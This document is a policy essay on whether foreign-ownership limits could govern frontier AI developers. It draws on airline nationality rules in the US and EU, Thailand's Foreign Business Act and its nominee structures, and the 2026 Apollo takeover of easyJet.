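# Foreign-ownership limits as a tool for governing frontier AI developers

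## Ownership, control and why states limit foreign holders

A foreign-ownership limit restricts how much of a company foreigners may own, or reserves control of the company for a state's own nationals. Airlines are the best-known case, but US law also reserves domestic shipping for vessels that US citizens own and operate, and many states restrict foreign investment in communications and energy, as the air transport association Hermes (2018) pointed out in a position paper. Foreigners may hold no more than a quarter of the votes in an American airline. US law sets no such cap for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Foreign companies and sovereign wealth funds (investment funds that states own) already hold shares in some of these developers. Should the law limit those holdings, as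 it does for airlines?

In an opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Elly Rostoum counted $10.5 trillion in investment commitments to the United States since 2025 and traced 51 per cent of that to foreign governments. The pledges cover chip factories, power plants and cloud computing, so the total is a poor guide to foreign investment in AI developers, and Rostoum allows that some of the money may never arrive. Rostoum's distinction between financing a company and governing it is more useful. The US military now uses frontier models in intelligence analysis, logistics and targeting, so it matters who can tell the developers of those models what to do, and their investors may or may not have that power.

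### How control of a company works

A share normally carries two kinds of rights. Economic rights entitle the holder to a portion of the profits, and of the proceeds if the company is bought. Voting rights let the holder vote at shareholders' meetings, most importantly to elect directors. The directors hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve budgets and large contracts. If every share has one vote, anyone with more than half the shares can choose the board and so run the company.

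Many companies issue more than one class of share, and these classes may have the same claim on profits but very different numbers of votes per share. Founders often keep a class with many votes per share, which lets them sell most of the company and still control it.

Suppose a company raises $100 million by issuing 1,000 shares at $100,000 each. A foreign fund buys 600 Class A shares with one vote each, and the founders, all local citizens, buy 400 Class B shares with six votes each. The fund has put up 60 per cent of the money and will collect 60 per cent of any dividend, but it has only 20 per cent of the votes. If the founders vote together, they can outvote the fund on any matter decided by simple majority. A law capping foreigners at 49 per cent of the capital would forbid this investment, but a law capping them at 25 per cent of the votes would allow it. The Dutch airline KLM made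 a similar investment in 1989, when it supplied about 57 per cent of the equity in the company formed to buy Northwest Airlines and held 5 per cent of its voting shares, according to the US congressional audit office's *Issues Relating to Foreign Investment and Control of U.S. Airlines* (GAO, 2003).

Votes are only one source of influence over a company. The fund in the example might negotiate the right to appoint two of the five directors, who would read the board papers and hear the company's plans. It might obtain a veto over the annual budget, new share issues or the choice of chief executive. A veto would not let the fund run the company, but the founders would consult it before trying anything it could block. Debt can give the fund as much influence. If it has also lent the company $200 million and can demand repayment when the company breaks the loan's terms, it may be able to push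 the company into bankruptcy without holding a single vote. A supplier that has invested nothing can have similar leverage if the company cannot operate without its chips or data centres and cannot get them elsewhere.

Regulators who have had to judge control take this wider view. GAO found that the US Department of Transportation looked at voting rights, significant contracts with business partners, and the terms of debt and bankruptcy agreements to decide whether Americans actually controlled an airline.

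The name on a company's share register may belong to a nominee, someone who holds the shares for another person. The person who ultimately gains from the shares is the beneficial owner. Rostoum notes that private equity firms need not disclose their investors, so even a company that wants to know its foreign holders may not be able to list them.

### Four legal tools

The simplest tool is an ownership cap, a fixed percentage that foreigners may not exceed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which tracks investment rules in 104 economies, reported in *Global FDI restrictions rise for the first time since 2018* (2025) that equity caps remain the most widespread barrier to foreign investors, especially in transport, media, telecommunications and agriculture. Investors know a cap in advance, and officials can check compliance against a register. But a cap restricts only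 what its percentage measures. If it covers capital, foreigners can still hold a larger share of the votes, and if it covers votes, they can still gain influence through vetoes, loans and contracts.

A state can instead attach a nationality condition to a licence. Airlines need an operating licence to fly, and both the United States and the European Union give one only to companies that their own nationals own and control. The advantage over a bare cap is that the condition lasts as long as the licence does. In the United States, GAO reported, officials review an airline's citizenship after any substantial change in its ownership, management or operations. An airline that fails the test could lose the right to do business, which is a heavier threat than a fine. The airline condition is also hard for one state to drop alone. According to a World Economic Forum white paper that argues for abolishing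 it, the nationality rule combines national caps with clauses in bilateral treaties that let a state refuse international routes to a foreign-owned airline.

Governments can also review each deal instead of setting a percentage limit. Officials consider who is buying, what the company does and what rights the buyer would get, and then clear the investment or stop it. The main American example is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which President Gerald Ford established after the 1973 oil embargo, when many Americans feared that oil exporters would buy up US companies. The OECD recorded that several of its members broadened or strengthened their security screening in 2024, and that two economies outside the organisation adopted new screening systems covering all sectors. Reviewers can consider a veto or a supply contract that an ownership cap would not cover,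 but investors face delays and do not know the outcome beforehand.

The last tool is approval with conditions, often set out in a mitigation agreement, under which the foreign investor accepts limits on what it may see or decide. In the Northwest case the Department of Transportation required KLM to put part of its holding into a voting trust, in which trustees hold the shares and vote them in place of the owner. Conditions can be tailored to the danger, but somebody has to check for years that the parties are keeping to them, which may explain some officials' impatience with conditions. *Navigating in the dark foreign direct investment landscape remains unpredictable*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, reported that CFIUS still insists on security agreements in some cases, although the Trump administration has said it would prefer simply to approve or reject deals.

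States combine these tools. Rules on key foreign personnel, for example, usually accompany an ownership cap or a licence. The OECD's *FDI Regulatory Restrictiveness Index*, which scores how far each country's laws restrict foreign investors, has a separate category for these personnel rules.

### Why states set limits

Governments defend these limits on several grounds, and a rule that serves one may do nothing for another.

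Defence is the oldest argument for limiting foreign ownership of airlines. US airlines volunteer aircraft to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which gives the Department of Defense extra transport in an emergency. In 1992, GAO reported the department's concern that foreign investors might discourage airlines from taking part. A limit on foreign control addresses this concern because it governs who can refuse a request in a crisis. A foreign pension fund with non-voting shares would have little influence over that decision.

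Secrecy is a different concern, because information can leak through a very small stake. An investor with 3 per cent of the shares, a board seat and access to the laboratories will learn far more than one that holds 30 per cent and only reads the annual report. Share caps are therefore poorly suited to protecting secrets. Limits on access fit better, and they can apply whatever the size of the holding. Some already exist. Rostoum observes that even where officials have approved a foreign owner, the law may bar the company from sharing controlled technology with it.

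Some states use ownership limits as bargaining chips, shutting out foreigners until their governments open the same industry in return. GAO noted that the United States could reserve the right to invest in its airlines for carriers from countries that give better access to their markets, or that do not subsidise their own airlines. A number of governments responding to a survey by the UN aviation agency also pressed for reciprocity in air services agreements (ICAO, *Report of the Survey on Barriers to Market Access*, 2025). Reciprocity requires limits that differ from country to country and that a treaty can lift, because a permanent cap on all foreign holders leaves negotiators with nothing to offer.

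Regulators also want to be able to supervise the company. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Ownership and Control Liberalisation* (2006) lists the need for clear lines of responsibility and the danger of "flags of convenience" among the arguments against relaxing airline ownership rules. The phrase comes from shipping, where owners register vessels in states with lax supervision. Requiring a company to have its registration, main offices and responsible managers in the country helps much more here than restricting the nationality of its shareholders. An American-owned company that moved its staff and equipment abroad would be harder for US officials to inspect than a foreign-owned one in California.

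The most disputed reason for limiting foreign ownership is to protect domestic industry. In the 1970s and 1980s, according to the OECD, governments often justified equity restrictions and compulsory joint ventures as ways to shelter young industries, save jobs, secure a domestic share of the profits and obtain foreign technology. If the aim is to keep profits at home, the law must count economic rights, and it should exclude a fund with 60 per cent of the economic rights even if it has only 20 per cent of the votes. The OECD says that such regimes had some successes but deterred investment and reduced competition, and it cites evidence that countries with fewer restrictions attract more foreign investment. Countries that open up usually change other policies at the same time, so this association does not show how much investment the restrictions themselves deter. The World Economic Forum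 makes a more specific complaint about airlines, that having fewer permitted investors raises their cost of capital.

### Thailand and the trouble with counting shares

Thailand's Foreign Business Act relies on one number to serve many purposes. The Act replaced a 1972 decree and sorts restricted businesses into three lists, according to the English text from Thailand's Department of Business Development, *Foreign Business Act* (1999). Foreigners may not enter businesses on List One, which include newspapers, rice farming, land trading and casting Buddha images. They need a minister's permission, with cabinet approval, to enter those on List Two, which covers arms, domestic transport, mining and traditional crafts. List Three covers trades in which Thais are "not yet ready to compete", such as law, accounting, hotels and most other services, and an official may license foreigners to enter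 them. Ministers can attach conditions to a licence, including how many foreign directors must live in Thailand and how much the company may borrow relative to its capital.

None of this affects a company that the law regards as Thai. Under section 4, a company registered in Thailand is a foreigner if foreigners hold at least half of its capital shares or contributed at least half of its capital. The definition does not mention voting rights.

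Foreigners can hold most of the votes in a company that still counts as Thai under Thailand's Foreign Business Act. *Legal Problems Concerning Nominee Arrangements in Relation to Foreign Business* (Supasit Saypan, *Thammasat Business Law Journal*, 2020) describes how. Thai shareholders take a majority of the shares, in a preference class that has, for example, one vote for every ten shares, and foreigners take the rest with full votes. If the split is 510 shares to 490, the Thais have 51 votes and the foreigners have 490, or about 91 per cent. The company may still go into businesses that the Act closes to foreigners. The Council of State, the government's legal adviser, found such preference shares valid, reasoning that a company's founders may settle the rights attached to its shares as a private matter. Companies have been built in roughly this way since the 1972 decree, according to *Changes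 to Thailand's foreign business laws* (Nishimura & Asahi, 2025).

The Act does punish nominees: under section 36, a Thai who holds shares on a foreigner's behalf to get round the law faces up to three years in prison and a fine of up to one million baht. A Thai who invests real money in low-vote shares and keeps the dividends commits no offence, but looks the same on the share register as one who merely lends a name. Saypan complained that the law gave no clear criteria for telling them apart, and that the few investigations fell mostly on small businesses such as bars and restaurants. Officials responded by treating lawful share structures as a possible sign of nominee holding. Deloitte (2023) advised clients that investigators pay special attention to companies with both ordinary and preference shares, and to those where foreign shareholders' rights outweigh those of the Thais. This scrutiny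 catches some evaders but leaves honest joint ventures unsure of their position.

Rewriting the definition of a foreign business would be cleaner, and Thailand has tried. In 2007 the cabinet approved a draft that counted votes as well as capital. Foreign businesses protested that the Ministry of Commerce had accepted their share structures for years. The draft did not change the definition, which still depends on capital shares, as the law firm Luther explained early in 2026 in *Thailand tightens rules on foreign shareholding*. A loophole is harder to close after a government has tolerated it for decades, because many of its defenders are investors the government wants to keep.

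Thailand has tightened enforcement of its foreign-ownership rules. In April 2025 the ministry announced plans to inspect 46,918 businesses, Nishimura & Asahi reported. A year later it was reviewing the whole Foreign Business Act. Officials said that many investors treated fines as a cost of doing business and set up again with new nominees, according to The Nation's *Thai Government to Reform Foreign Business Act to Combat "Proxy" Investment* (2026). They also struggled with circular holdings, in which two companies each own a majority of the other and nobody can say whether either is foreign. By November the checks covered the source of Thai shareholders' money, beneficial ownership and actual control, according to Thailand Business News' *Thailand Tightens Foreign Ownership Oversight While Opening Key Service Sectors* (2026).

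That month a Bangkok court convicted the Thai affiliate of a Chinese state-owned construction group, its Chinese director and three Thai shareholders. The affiliate was helping to build the office tower that collapsed in the March 2025 earthquake, killing at least 92 people. The court sentenced the director to three years in prison and ordered the affiliate to cease operations, as ABC News reported in *A Chinese executive is convicted* (2026). The case depended on proof that the three Thais were nominees. If they had invested their own money in return for one vote per ten shares, the company would have been Thai under section 4, regardless of who controlled it.

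## European airlines: majority ownership and effective control

Thailand's Foreign Business Act counts only capital, while the European Union's rule for airlines covers both capital and votes. The EU rule also tests who runs the company in practice. It arose because an airline's right to fly abroad depends on its nationality, a condition few other industries share.

### Traffic rights

Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, an airline needs permission from each state whose territory its scheduled international flights enter. States exchange these permissions, known as traffic rights, in air services agreements, usually between two countries. Each government then designates the airlines that may use its rights. Under most agreements, designation depends on who owns and controls the airline (Buissing, *Navigating Airline Nationality*, 2024).

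Kenya might let Dutch airlines fly to Nairobi in return for Kenyan airlines' access to Amsterdam. If an airline from a Gulf state then bought a Dutch carrier, it could use the Nairobi route even though its own government had offered Kenya nothing, so Kenya would want to be able to refuse. An airline bought by foreign owners may therefore keep its aircraft, staff and airport slots but lose its long-distance routes. Countries rarely withdraw routes for this reason, but in 2010, after the German group Lufthansa had bought Austrian Airlines, Russia questioned whether the airline was still Austrian and threatened to ban its flights.

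Some traffic-rights agreements depend on where an airline is based rather than who owns it. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice allowed Portugal to require its national airline, TAP, to keep its principal place of business in the country, because TAP would otherwise have lost traffic rights under Portugal's agreements with certain non-EU states.

Which member state an airline's owners came from stopped mattering for most purposes when EU countries opened their aviation markets to one another in three steps between 1987 and 1992. An airline licensed by any member state may now fly between any two points in the Union. This gave the EU a second reason for a nationality rule, because a non-EU airline that bought a European carrier outright would gain access to the whole internal market while its own government kept European airlines out.

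European airlines thus face two tests. EU law accepts owners from any member state, but a treaty partner may require a Dutch airline to be Dutch-owned. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Regulation (EC) No 1008/2008* (2019), 114 non-EU countries had agreed by 2013 to accept airlines with owners from anywhere in the Union. Russia, Nigeria and South Africa had still not agreed when Buissing wrote.

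Frontier AI developers have no traffic rights to lose, so this reason for a nationality rule does not apply to them, although the European method of judging control might.

### What Article 4(f) requires

Regulation 1008/2008 governs the EU's internal aviation market. Under Article 4(f), an airline can hold an operating licence only if member states or their nationals "own more than 50 %" of it and "effectively control it", either directly or through other companies. The EU can relax this rule by treaty with a particular country. An airline that stops meeting either condition loses its licence and with it the right to fly within the Union.

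National authorities enforce the rule. Each airline applies for its licence in the member state where it has its principal place of business, and must then report any change in a single shareholding of 10 per cent or more. The Commission can also investigate, and if it concludes that a licence breaches the Regulation, it sends its findings to the national authority, which has 15 working days to comment. The Commission can then ask the authority to correct the problem, or to suspend or revoke the licence. If the authority has not acted by the Commission's deadline, the airline loses its right to fly within the EU.

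The Commission has hardly used this power. It made 13 assessments between 2008 and 2017 and closed them all with administrative letters. Its only formal decision on an airline's nationality dates from 1995, under an earlier regulation. Some enforcement happened through negotiation instead, with several member states requiring airlines to change their corporate structure before they would grant or renew a licence.

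A European airline has to prove that it complies, whereas in Thailand, prosecutors in the case against the construction affiliate had to show that three shareholders were nominees. A licensing authority with doubts can ask the airline for its share register, articles of association and shareholder agreements, and may reject an application if the airline does not provide the evidence. Putting the burden of proof on the airline matters a great deal when the facts are in private contracts that officials would struggle to find themselves.

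### Who counts as an owner

The European Commission's *Interpretative guidelines on Regulation (EC) No 1008/2008* (2017) explain how the Commission reads the two conditions. They create no new obligations, and the Court of Justice could overrule them, but no other document sets out the European test in as much detail.

Ownership means equity capital. To decide whether a security is equity, the Commission looks at whether it gives the holder a say in company decisions and a share of the profits and of whatever remains after liquidation. Capital that does not confer these rights "to an appreciable extent" generally does not count. Options to buy shares do not count towards ownership until the holder uses them, though they may affect control if they help a minority investor get its way.

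The Commission then traces ownership upwards until it reaches a state or an individual, since only individuals can have the nationality of a member state. A holding company in Luxembourg therefore counts as European only to the extent that its ultimate owners do. Nationals of Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland count as EU nationals under agreements with those countries.

Tracing an airline's ownership to individual citizens does not exclude non-EU investors who acquire citizenship of a member state. One European airline complained to the Commission about investors who had become Cypriot citizens by making large investments, and the British and German authorities raised the same concern. The Commission expects a genuine connection between a new citizen and the country, but member states decide whom to naturalise. Ownership of listed airlines is also hard to trace because their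 shares change hands daily, usually through custodians and nominees. Buissing doubts that even the airlines' own registers of shareholders' nationality can be accurate.

It is harder to determine whether EU shareholders own more than half of an airline when they hold their shares through another company. The guidelines address this with an example in which EU shareholders own 55 per cent of company A, which owns 60 per cent of airline B. Non-EU shareholders own the rest of A and directly own the other 40 per cent of B.

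EU shareholders who own 55 per cent of A control its votes, and because A owns 60 per cent of B, they control B's votes too. If B pays out €100 million, however, €40 million goes to its direct foreign shareholders and €60 million to A. When A passes that on, its EU shareholders receive €33 million and its foreign shareholders €27 million. EU shareholders therefore receive 33 per cent of B's profits (0.55 × 0.60) and foreign shareholders 67 per cent.

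The Commission would normally accept B, provided that all shares carry equal votes and no side agreement takes A's decisions out of European hands. In its view, one-third of the profits may still be an appreciable extent, although a reader of "own more than 50 %" alone would probably expect the opposite result. The guidelines set no minimum share of profits. If Europeans owned just over half of the first company in a chain of three, and each company owned just over half of the next, the Europeans would receive about an eighth of the last company's profits but control all its decisions. The Commission judges each such case individually and might well object long before that point. Still, once an intermediate company is involved, the ownership condition mostly protects European votes rather than capping foreign capital.

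### Who runs the airline

The Regulation defines effective control as a relationship that confers "the possibility of directly or indirectly exercising a decisive influence" on a company, through rights, contracts or any other means. Because the definition requires only the possibility of decisive influence, an investor who has never exercised it may still have control.

To apply this definition, the Commission asks who can bring about strategic decisions: appointing senior managers, adopting the budget and business plan, and making major investments. EU shareholders must be able to push these decisions through, because the power only to block them is not control. Officials first identify every decision-making body, from the shareholders' meeting to internal committees, and note who appoints its members, how many must attend and what majority it needs. They then look at shareholders' rights,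 finance and commercial ties.

The Commission accepts a foreign investor's vetoes if they protect the value of its stake. It regards vetoes as normal when they cover large issues of new shares, changes to the rights attached to the investor's shares, or liquidation, because an investor with 40 per cent of an airline could lose heavily from such steps. It looks more closely at vetoes over asset purchases, investments, loans and ordinary contracts, because an investor could use these to hold up day-to-day business. Other rights can have the same effect as vetoes. If a board must decide by consensus, every director has a veto, and if only the foreign shareholder may propose a chief executive, the others can only choose among its candidates.

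Non-EU investors may own up to one share short of half of an airline, but a foreign stake above 30 per cent generally calls for an in-depth assessment because many shareholders do not vote. If one foreign investor holds 35 per cent and the owners of only half the remaining shares vote, the investor can outvote them by 35 to 32.5. A smaller stake may also need examination where ownership is widely spread.

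For an airline's management, the test of effective control is who controls the appointment and dismissal of managers, and whether people in key positions have links to the foreign shareholder. The managers' nationality does not count in itself, so an airline with an American chief executive may be under European control, and one with an entirely European board may not be.

A put option, which lets an investor sell its shares back to the company or to the other shareholders at a set price when a specified event occurs, can be as powerful as a vote. For example, a Gulf airline with no vote on a European carrier's routes might have the right to demand €300 million for its stake if the carrier changes its route network. The carrier would hesitate to change a route if it could not find the money. The Commission accepts put options that guard against dilution, which is the fall in an investor's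 percentage stake when the company issues new shares, but is wary of those that many different events can trigger. It also accepts a temporary ban on share sales that binds both sides, but a ban that only the foreign investor can enforce may point to an imbalance. A right of first refusal over other holders' shares becomes a problem if the foreign investor can also fix the price.

An investor can also influence an airline's decisions through the conditions it sets before investing. It may reasonably require audited accounts or a restructuring of old debts. But if it requires a particular business plan, the appointment of key staff or a cooperation agreement with itself, it may be making decisions that the European majority is supposed to control.

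An investor can also gain influence by financing the airline after the deal. The Commission compares an investor's share of the airline's financing, including loans, guarantees and debt waivers, with its share of the equity. An investor that holds 30 per cent of the equity and provides 30 per cent of the financing has generally gained only the influence that comes with its shares. If it provides far more, the European shareholders may have to accept demands they have a legal right to refuse. Airlines can become dependent on such investors. In 2017, Air Berlin collapsed and Alitalia went into special administration after Etihad of Abu Dhabi, an investor in both, withdrew its financial support. The Commission's evaluators could not establish why Etihad withdrew or whether more funding would have saved either airline.

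Commercial ties are the last item on the Commission's list. Airlines often sell seats on each other's flights or run routes as joint ventures. A carrier that gets much of its traffic this way may have to support its partner's strategy, especially if ending the cooperation would also cause the partner to exit as a shareholder. The guidelines discuss this dependence only where the partner owns shares. The Regulation's phrase "any other means" might cover a lender or supplier that owns no shares, but the Commission has never ruled on such a case.

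### Swissair and Sabena

The 1995 decision concerned Swissair's purchase of 49.5 per cent of the votes in Sabena, Belgium's struggling national airline. Switzerland was outside the European Community, and Swissair wanted access to the Community's market. According to Buissing, Swissair could appoint half of Sabena's board and elect the chairman if the votes were tied. It also held special participation certificates that would have raised its share of the capital, but the Commission excluded them because it decided they were not equity. The Commission also excluded Swissair's warrants to buy more shares, because Swissair had agreed not to use them to go above 49.5 per cent unless the law changed.

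The European Commission found that Belgians still had effective control of Sabena and approved Swissair's investment. In a parallel ruling under merger law, it found that Sabena's board could not appoint a chief executive without joint approval, which gave Swissair a veto over the most important appointment in the company. Under the Commission's later guidelines, an EU shareholder that shares control with a foreigner under merger law may still have effective control under the airline rule, as long as the foreigner does not have sole control. That is difficult to reconcile with another sentence in the same guidelines, which requires EU nationals to exercise effective control exclusively. In practice, the Commission asks whether European influence exceeds foreign influence on balance.

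Political circumstances helped Swissair, since the Community was negotiating with Switzerland to lift ownership restrictions on both sides, and the Commission described the Sabena agreements as essentially transitional. Buissing compares the Commission's approach with the stricter conditions that American officials put on KLM's stake in Northwest, and concludes that the Commission was more pragmatic and perhaps more open to political considerations. The decision is therefore a weak guide to how the Commission would treat a similar bid from a less friendly country.

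Later events support the description of the deal as transitional. Swissair's parent company agreed to raise its stake to 85 per cent once the Swiss-EU agreements took effect, according to Swissinfo's *SAir Group gets go-ahead for Belgian airline take-over*. It then tried to back out of the purchase, and the Belgian government threatened to sue, FlightGlobal reported. By then Swissair had also had to pay a fifth of a €250 million rescue package. Although the Commission had examined how Swissair might dominate Sabena, the Belgian state ended up using the contract to extract money from Swissair.

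### How the large groups comply

Three groups own most of Europe's former national airlines, and each parent company has to show that it remains majority-European while its shares trade freely.

Lufthansa has one vote per share and relies on a series of steps in German law and its own articles to limit foreign ownership. If foreigners reach 40 per cent of the shares, the company may buy back some of its own shares. At 45 per cent it may issue new shares worth up to 10 per cent of its capital. If only Europeans bought them, the foreign holding would fall from 45 to about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent Lufthansa may stop foreigners from buying, require the most recent buyers to sell, restrict their votes and, as a last resort, take the shares away. At the end of 2023, non-German holders, including other Europeans, owned 26.6 per cent, well below all three levels.

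Air France-KLM must announce publicly when non-EU holders pass 45 per cent of its capital or votes, and may then start to force sales of shares. To monitor non-EU ownership, it requires anyone who acquires 0.5 per cent to report the holding. Its largest shareholders at the end of 2023 were the French state with 28 per cent and the Dutch state with 9.1 per cent, while China Eastern Airlines had 4.6 per cent and Delta 2.8 per cent.

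International Airlines Group (IAG), the Spanish-registered parent of British Airways and Iberia, has less room under the EU's limit on foreign ownership. Qatar Airways owned 25.14 per cent of it at the end of 2023, and British shareholders no longer count as EU shareholders. IAG keeps separate registers of Spanish, British, EU and non-EU shareholders, and its board can set a ceiling on non-EU holdings, suspend votes and compel sales. EU nationals held seven of its eleven board seats.

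IAG and Air France-KLM have added another layer of ownership below their parent companies to satisfy countries that still want an airline to have a single nationality. In four of their airlines, the group holds just under half the votes and most or all of the economic rights, and someone of the required nationality holds the rest of the votes. Buissing took the figures from the groups' annual reports for 2023.

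| Airline | Group's share of votes | Group's economic rights | Who holds the other votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLM | 49% | 100% | Two Dutch foundations (44.84%), the Dutch state (5.92%) and small holders |
| Iberia | 49.9% | 100%, partly through British Airways | Garanair, a Spanish company set up for the purpose (50.1%) |
| British Airways | 49.9% | 100%, partly through Iberia | A UK-based trust (50.1%) |
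| Aer Lingus | 49.75% | A majority | An Irish-based trust (50.25%) |

Such vehicles are not always necessary. Lufthansa owns all the shares and votes in Swiss, Austrian Airlines and Brussels Airlines, yet each still holds a licence from its home country. These subsidiaries keep their routes because treaty partners accept an airline based in the country that designates it, accept EU-wide ownership or waive the ownership condition. Buissing considers this the least certain of the three arrangements because the routes then depend on other governments' tolerance. Iberia, by contrast, kept a Spanish structure after its merger with British Airways so that it could keep flying to countries such as Argentina.

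### Form and purpose

The foundations and trusts may keep an airline national or only make it look national, depending on what the other country wants from the rule.

A treaty partner wants assurance that the rights it granted to the Netherlands will not end up with another country's airline. KLM still has its headquarters in Amstelveen, holds a Dutch licence, pays Dutch tax and answers to Dutch safety inspectors. Foreign governments have sometimes questioned its nationality, but it has kept its rights each time after explaining its shareholding. Those governments could have refused, so they presumably thought the arrangement gave them enough of what they had bargained for. Most of that assurance comes from where KLM is based, and the foundations add little except a Dutch majority on paper.

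The structures do not keep profits at home. KLM's parent receives all the profits that KLM distributes, and IAG receives all those distributed by Iberia and British Airways.

Control is more debatable. Buissing argues that Dutch nationals effectively control KLM, because all five managing directors were Dutch at the end of 2023 and they run its operations, fleet and finances. Under the Commission's guidelines, the directors' nationality would matter much less than who chooses and supervises them. KLM's parent recommends five of the nine members of the supervisory board, which must approve major decisions. By that test, KLM is probably not under Dutch control. EU law does not require it to be, because the parent itself counts as European, so the Commission does not need to decide the question.

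A voting company with no share in the profits also has little incentive to oppose the group that receives them. It loses nothing if the group moves routes from Madrid to London. Its members may have legal duties to defend the airline's nationality, and a government could appeal to those duties in a crisis, but Buissing describes no instance of a foundation or trust outvoting its group.

These vehicles would be even less useful in meeting the EU's own test. The Commission expects European owners to have an appreciable share of the profits as well as the votes, and Garanair has no economic interest in Iberia. If IAG itself fell into non-EU hands, a Spanish company with 50.1 per cent of the votes should not, on the Commission's reading, be enough to save Iberia's licence. *The evaluation of "1008"*, a commentary by the consultancy FleishmanHillard, reports that the Commission struggled with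 IAG after the United Kingdom left the EU. It observes that investors' influence over management is much harder to measure than their shares.

### What the rule has cost

In its 2019 evaluation, the Commission called the removal of ownership barriers inside the EU a success because it allowed the mergers that created the three groups. The Commission could not separate the benefits of this change from those of letting airlines fly freely within the EU, and it reached no firm view on the remaining limits on non-EU ownership.

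Its consultants surveyed airlines and licensing authorities. Thirteen of 19 airlines and nine of 16 member states believed that the rule harmed opportunities for mergers with non-EU companies, and 12 of the 19 airlines reported worse access to foreign capital. It was less clear whether this had driven any airline out of business. Eight authorities thought that the rule reduced the chances of avoiding bankruptcy, and the British authority cited Silverjet, which could not accept a non-EU offer and keep its licence. Only one airline agreed. Five airlines argued that healthy carriers had no trouble raising money, and that some foreign investors backed failing ones to get a foothold in the European market. These five had an obvious interest in keeping out rich competitors, and the samples were small, so the survey is better evidence of who favours the rule than of its effects.

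Complying with the rule also costs money. The evaluation cited a 2006 study by the economics consultancy Oxera, which found that the layers of holding companies, foundations and share classes used to comply raised airlines' cost of capital. The Commission did not estimate the cost of the ownership rule alone. Its estimate of €118.32 million for airlines' compliance between 2008 and 2017 covers the entire Regulation, including licensing checks and ticket-price rules.

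Ten of 17 airlines complained that countries enforced the rule inconsistently, some leniently and others so strictly that airlines had to change their business models. Such inconsistency is a predictable drawback of judging control case by case. Nine of 16 authorities had written criteria of their own, and three of the nine kept theirs internal.

Trade unions defended the rule because they expected a foreign owner to route long-haul passengers through its own hub and leave European airlines with feeder flights. The Commission regarded traffic rights as the main justification for the rule, but considered even that open to question. It took experience within the EU to suggest that airlines could protect their routes by adapting their structures, or that governments could do so by renegotiating treaties. The Commission made ownership and control one of three priorities for improvement, ahead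 of its planned revision of the Regulation.

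## The easyJet takeover and the voting limits that followed Brexit

The European rule depends on shareholders' nationality, so an airline can break it without any change in who owns its shares. British shareholders counted as EU nationals until the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020. Their change in status threatened the EU majority at three low-cost airlines with many British and other non-EU shareholders: Ryanair of Ireland, Wizz Air of Hungary, and easyJet, a British company that flies within the EU through an Austrian subsidiary.

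### Taking votes away from non-EU shareholders

Ryanair, Wizz Air and easyJet could not make EU investors buy more shares, so they limited what other shareholders could do. Ryanair's limits were the strictest. It had barred non-EU investors from buying its ordinary shares since 2002, and in January 2021 it extended the ban to British buyers and suspended the votes of every non-EU holder. Wizz Air suspended the votes on only enough non-EU shares to leave EU nationals with a majority. easyJet did the same, starting with the non-EU shares most recently added to its register. Ryanair lifted its purchase ban in March 2025 but kept the voting restriction.

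*Shareholders approve easyJet's £5.7bn Apollo takeover* (Cross, 2026) reported that EU investors held 35.07 per cent of easyJet in November 2026, which leaves 64.93 per cent with everyone else. To give the EU holders a majority of the votes, easyJet would have to suspend the votes on at least 29.86 per cent of all its shares.

EU nationals must own more than half of an airline under the EU's rule, but easyJet has managed with 35 per cent EU capital. This is probably because the Commission counts capital as equity only if it carries a say in decisions. Suspending foreign investors' votes reduces the foreign capital that counts, while those investors keep their money in the company and their right to dividends.

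### Two American bids

A US bidder for the whole of easyJet would need European partners, because buying out the existing shareholders would remove most of the airline's remaining EU ownership. Castlelake, an American investment firm active in aircraft finance, found two airline executives with EU nationality, Peter Bellew and Mark Breen. They would own an EU company with a controlling stake in the overall structure, according to the bidder's statement in DirectorsTalk's *easyJet receives Castlelake non-binding proposals under takeover rules*.

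The easyJet board rejected four bids, from £5.60 to £6.50 a share, complaining in one rejection of an "opaque ownership structure" and heavy borrowing. On 5 July 2026 it agreed in principle to £6.90 a share, or £5.5 billion, according to a timeline from the stock exchange operator Euronext. The shares rose only to £6.14, which suggests investors doubted the deal would go through. Euronext reported that Nick Longhurst of Marathon Asset Management, an investor, said questions remained over funding and control. Two executives are unlikely to have the money to buy control of a £5.5 billion company, and whoever lent it to them might have more influence over the airline than they would.

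Five days later the board switched to Apollo, a US private equity group. easyJet and Apollo's *Statement regarding possible offer for easyJet plc* (2026) announced an agreement in principle at £7.15 a share, or about £5.7 billion in total. The formal agreement, easyJet and Eagle Bidco's *Recommended Cash Acquisition of easyJet plc by Eagle Bidco Ltd* (2026), followed on 6 August. Eagle Bidco is the company Apollo's funds set up to make the purchase. The price was 81 per cent above easyJet's share price before the bidding began, and Castlelake withdrew.

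The companies then postponed the detailed shareholder document until 15 October to allow more talks with aviation regulators, according to an easyJet statement carried by MFN (2026). Later in October, Apollo changed its planned board to meet EU concerns, as ch-aviation's *Apollo reshapes easyJet takeover board to ease EU concerns* reported.

Shareholders approved the takeover on 11 November. Approval required a majority of those voting, holding at least 75 per cent of the shares voted. The shareholders in favour made up 83.29 per cent of those voting and held 97.07 per cent of the shares voted.

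The deal has received only some of the regulatory approvals it needs. By mid-October it had met the German and British competition conditions and the foreign-investment conditions in Austria, France and Malta, according to Airways Magazine's *easyJet Employee Representatives Oppose Apollo Takeover*. The August agreement also required investment approvals in Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. The authorities that license easyJet's Austrian, British and Swiss airlines also had to give any necessary consent, and not give notice that they intended to suspend or revoke a licence. Three days after the vote, Montor (2026), in *EasyJet vers Apollo, mais l’Europe peut faire dérailler le rachat*, still described the EU's ownership rule as the decisive obstacle. The companies expect to complete the takeover by the end of March 2027.

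### How Apollo means to keep the licence

Apollo plans to put easyJet under a new Jersey company, Eagle JVCo. Apollo's funds would hold at most 49.9 per cent of its ordinary shares, and a trust would hold up to 5 per cent for a management incentive scheme. Existing easyJet shareholders who chose shares in the new company over cash would hold between 45.1 and 49.9 per cent.

The founder's family matters most among them. Stelios, Clelia and Polys Haji-Ioannou own 15.31 per cent of easyJet and have committed to exchanging all of it for shares in the new company, one for one. Their 116 million shares would then be 45.1 per cent of the total, because the new company would have about 257 million shares, compared with about 758 million in easyJet today. Debt and non-voting, fixed-dividend preference shares would replace much of the missing equity. The financial news service 9fin put the buyout funding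 at £3.5 billion.

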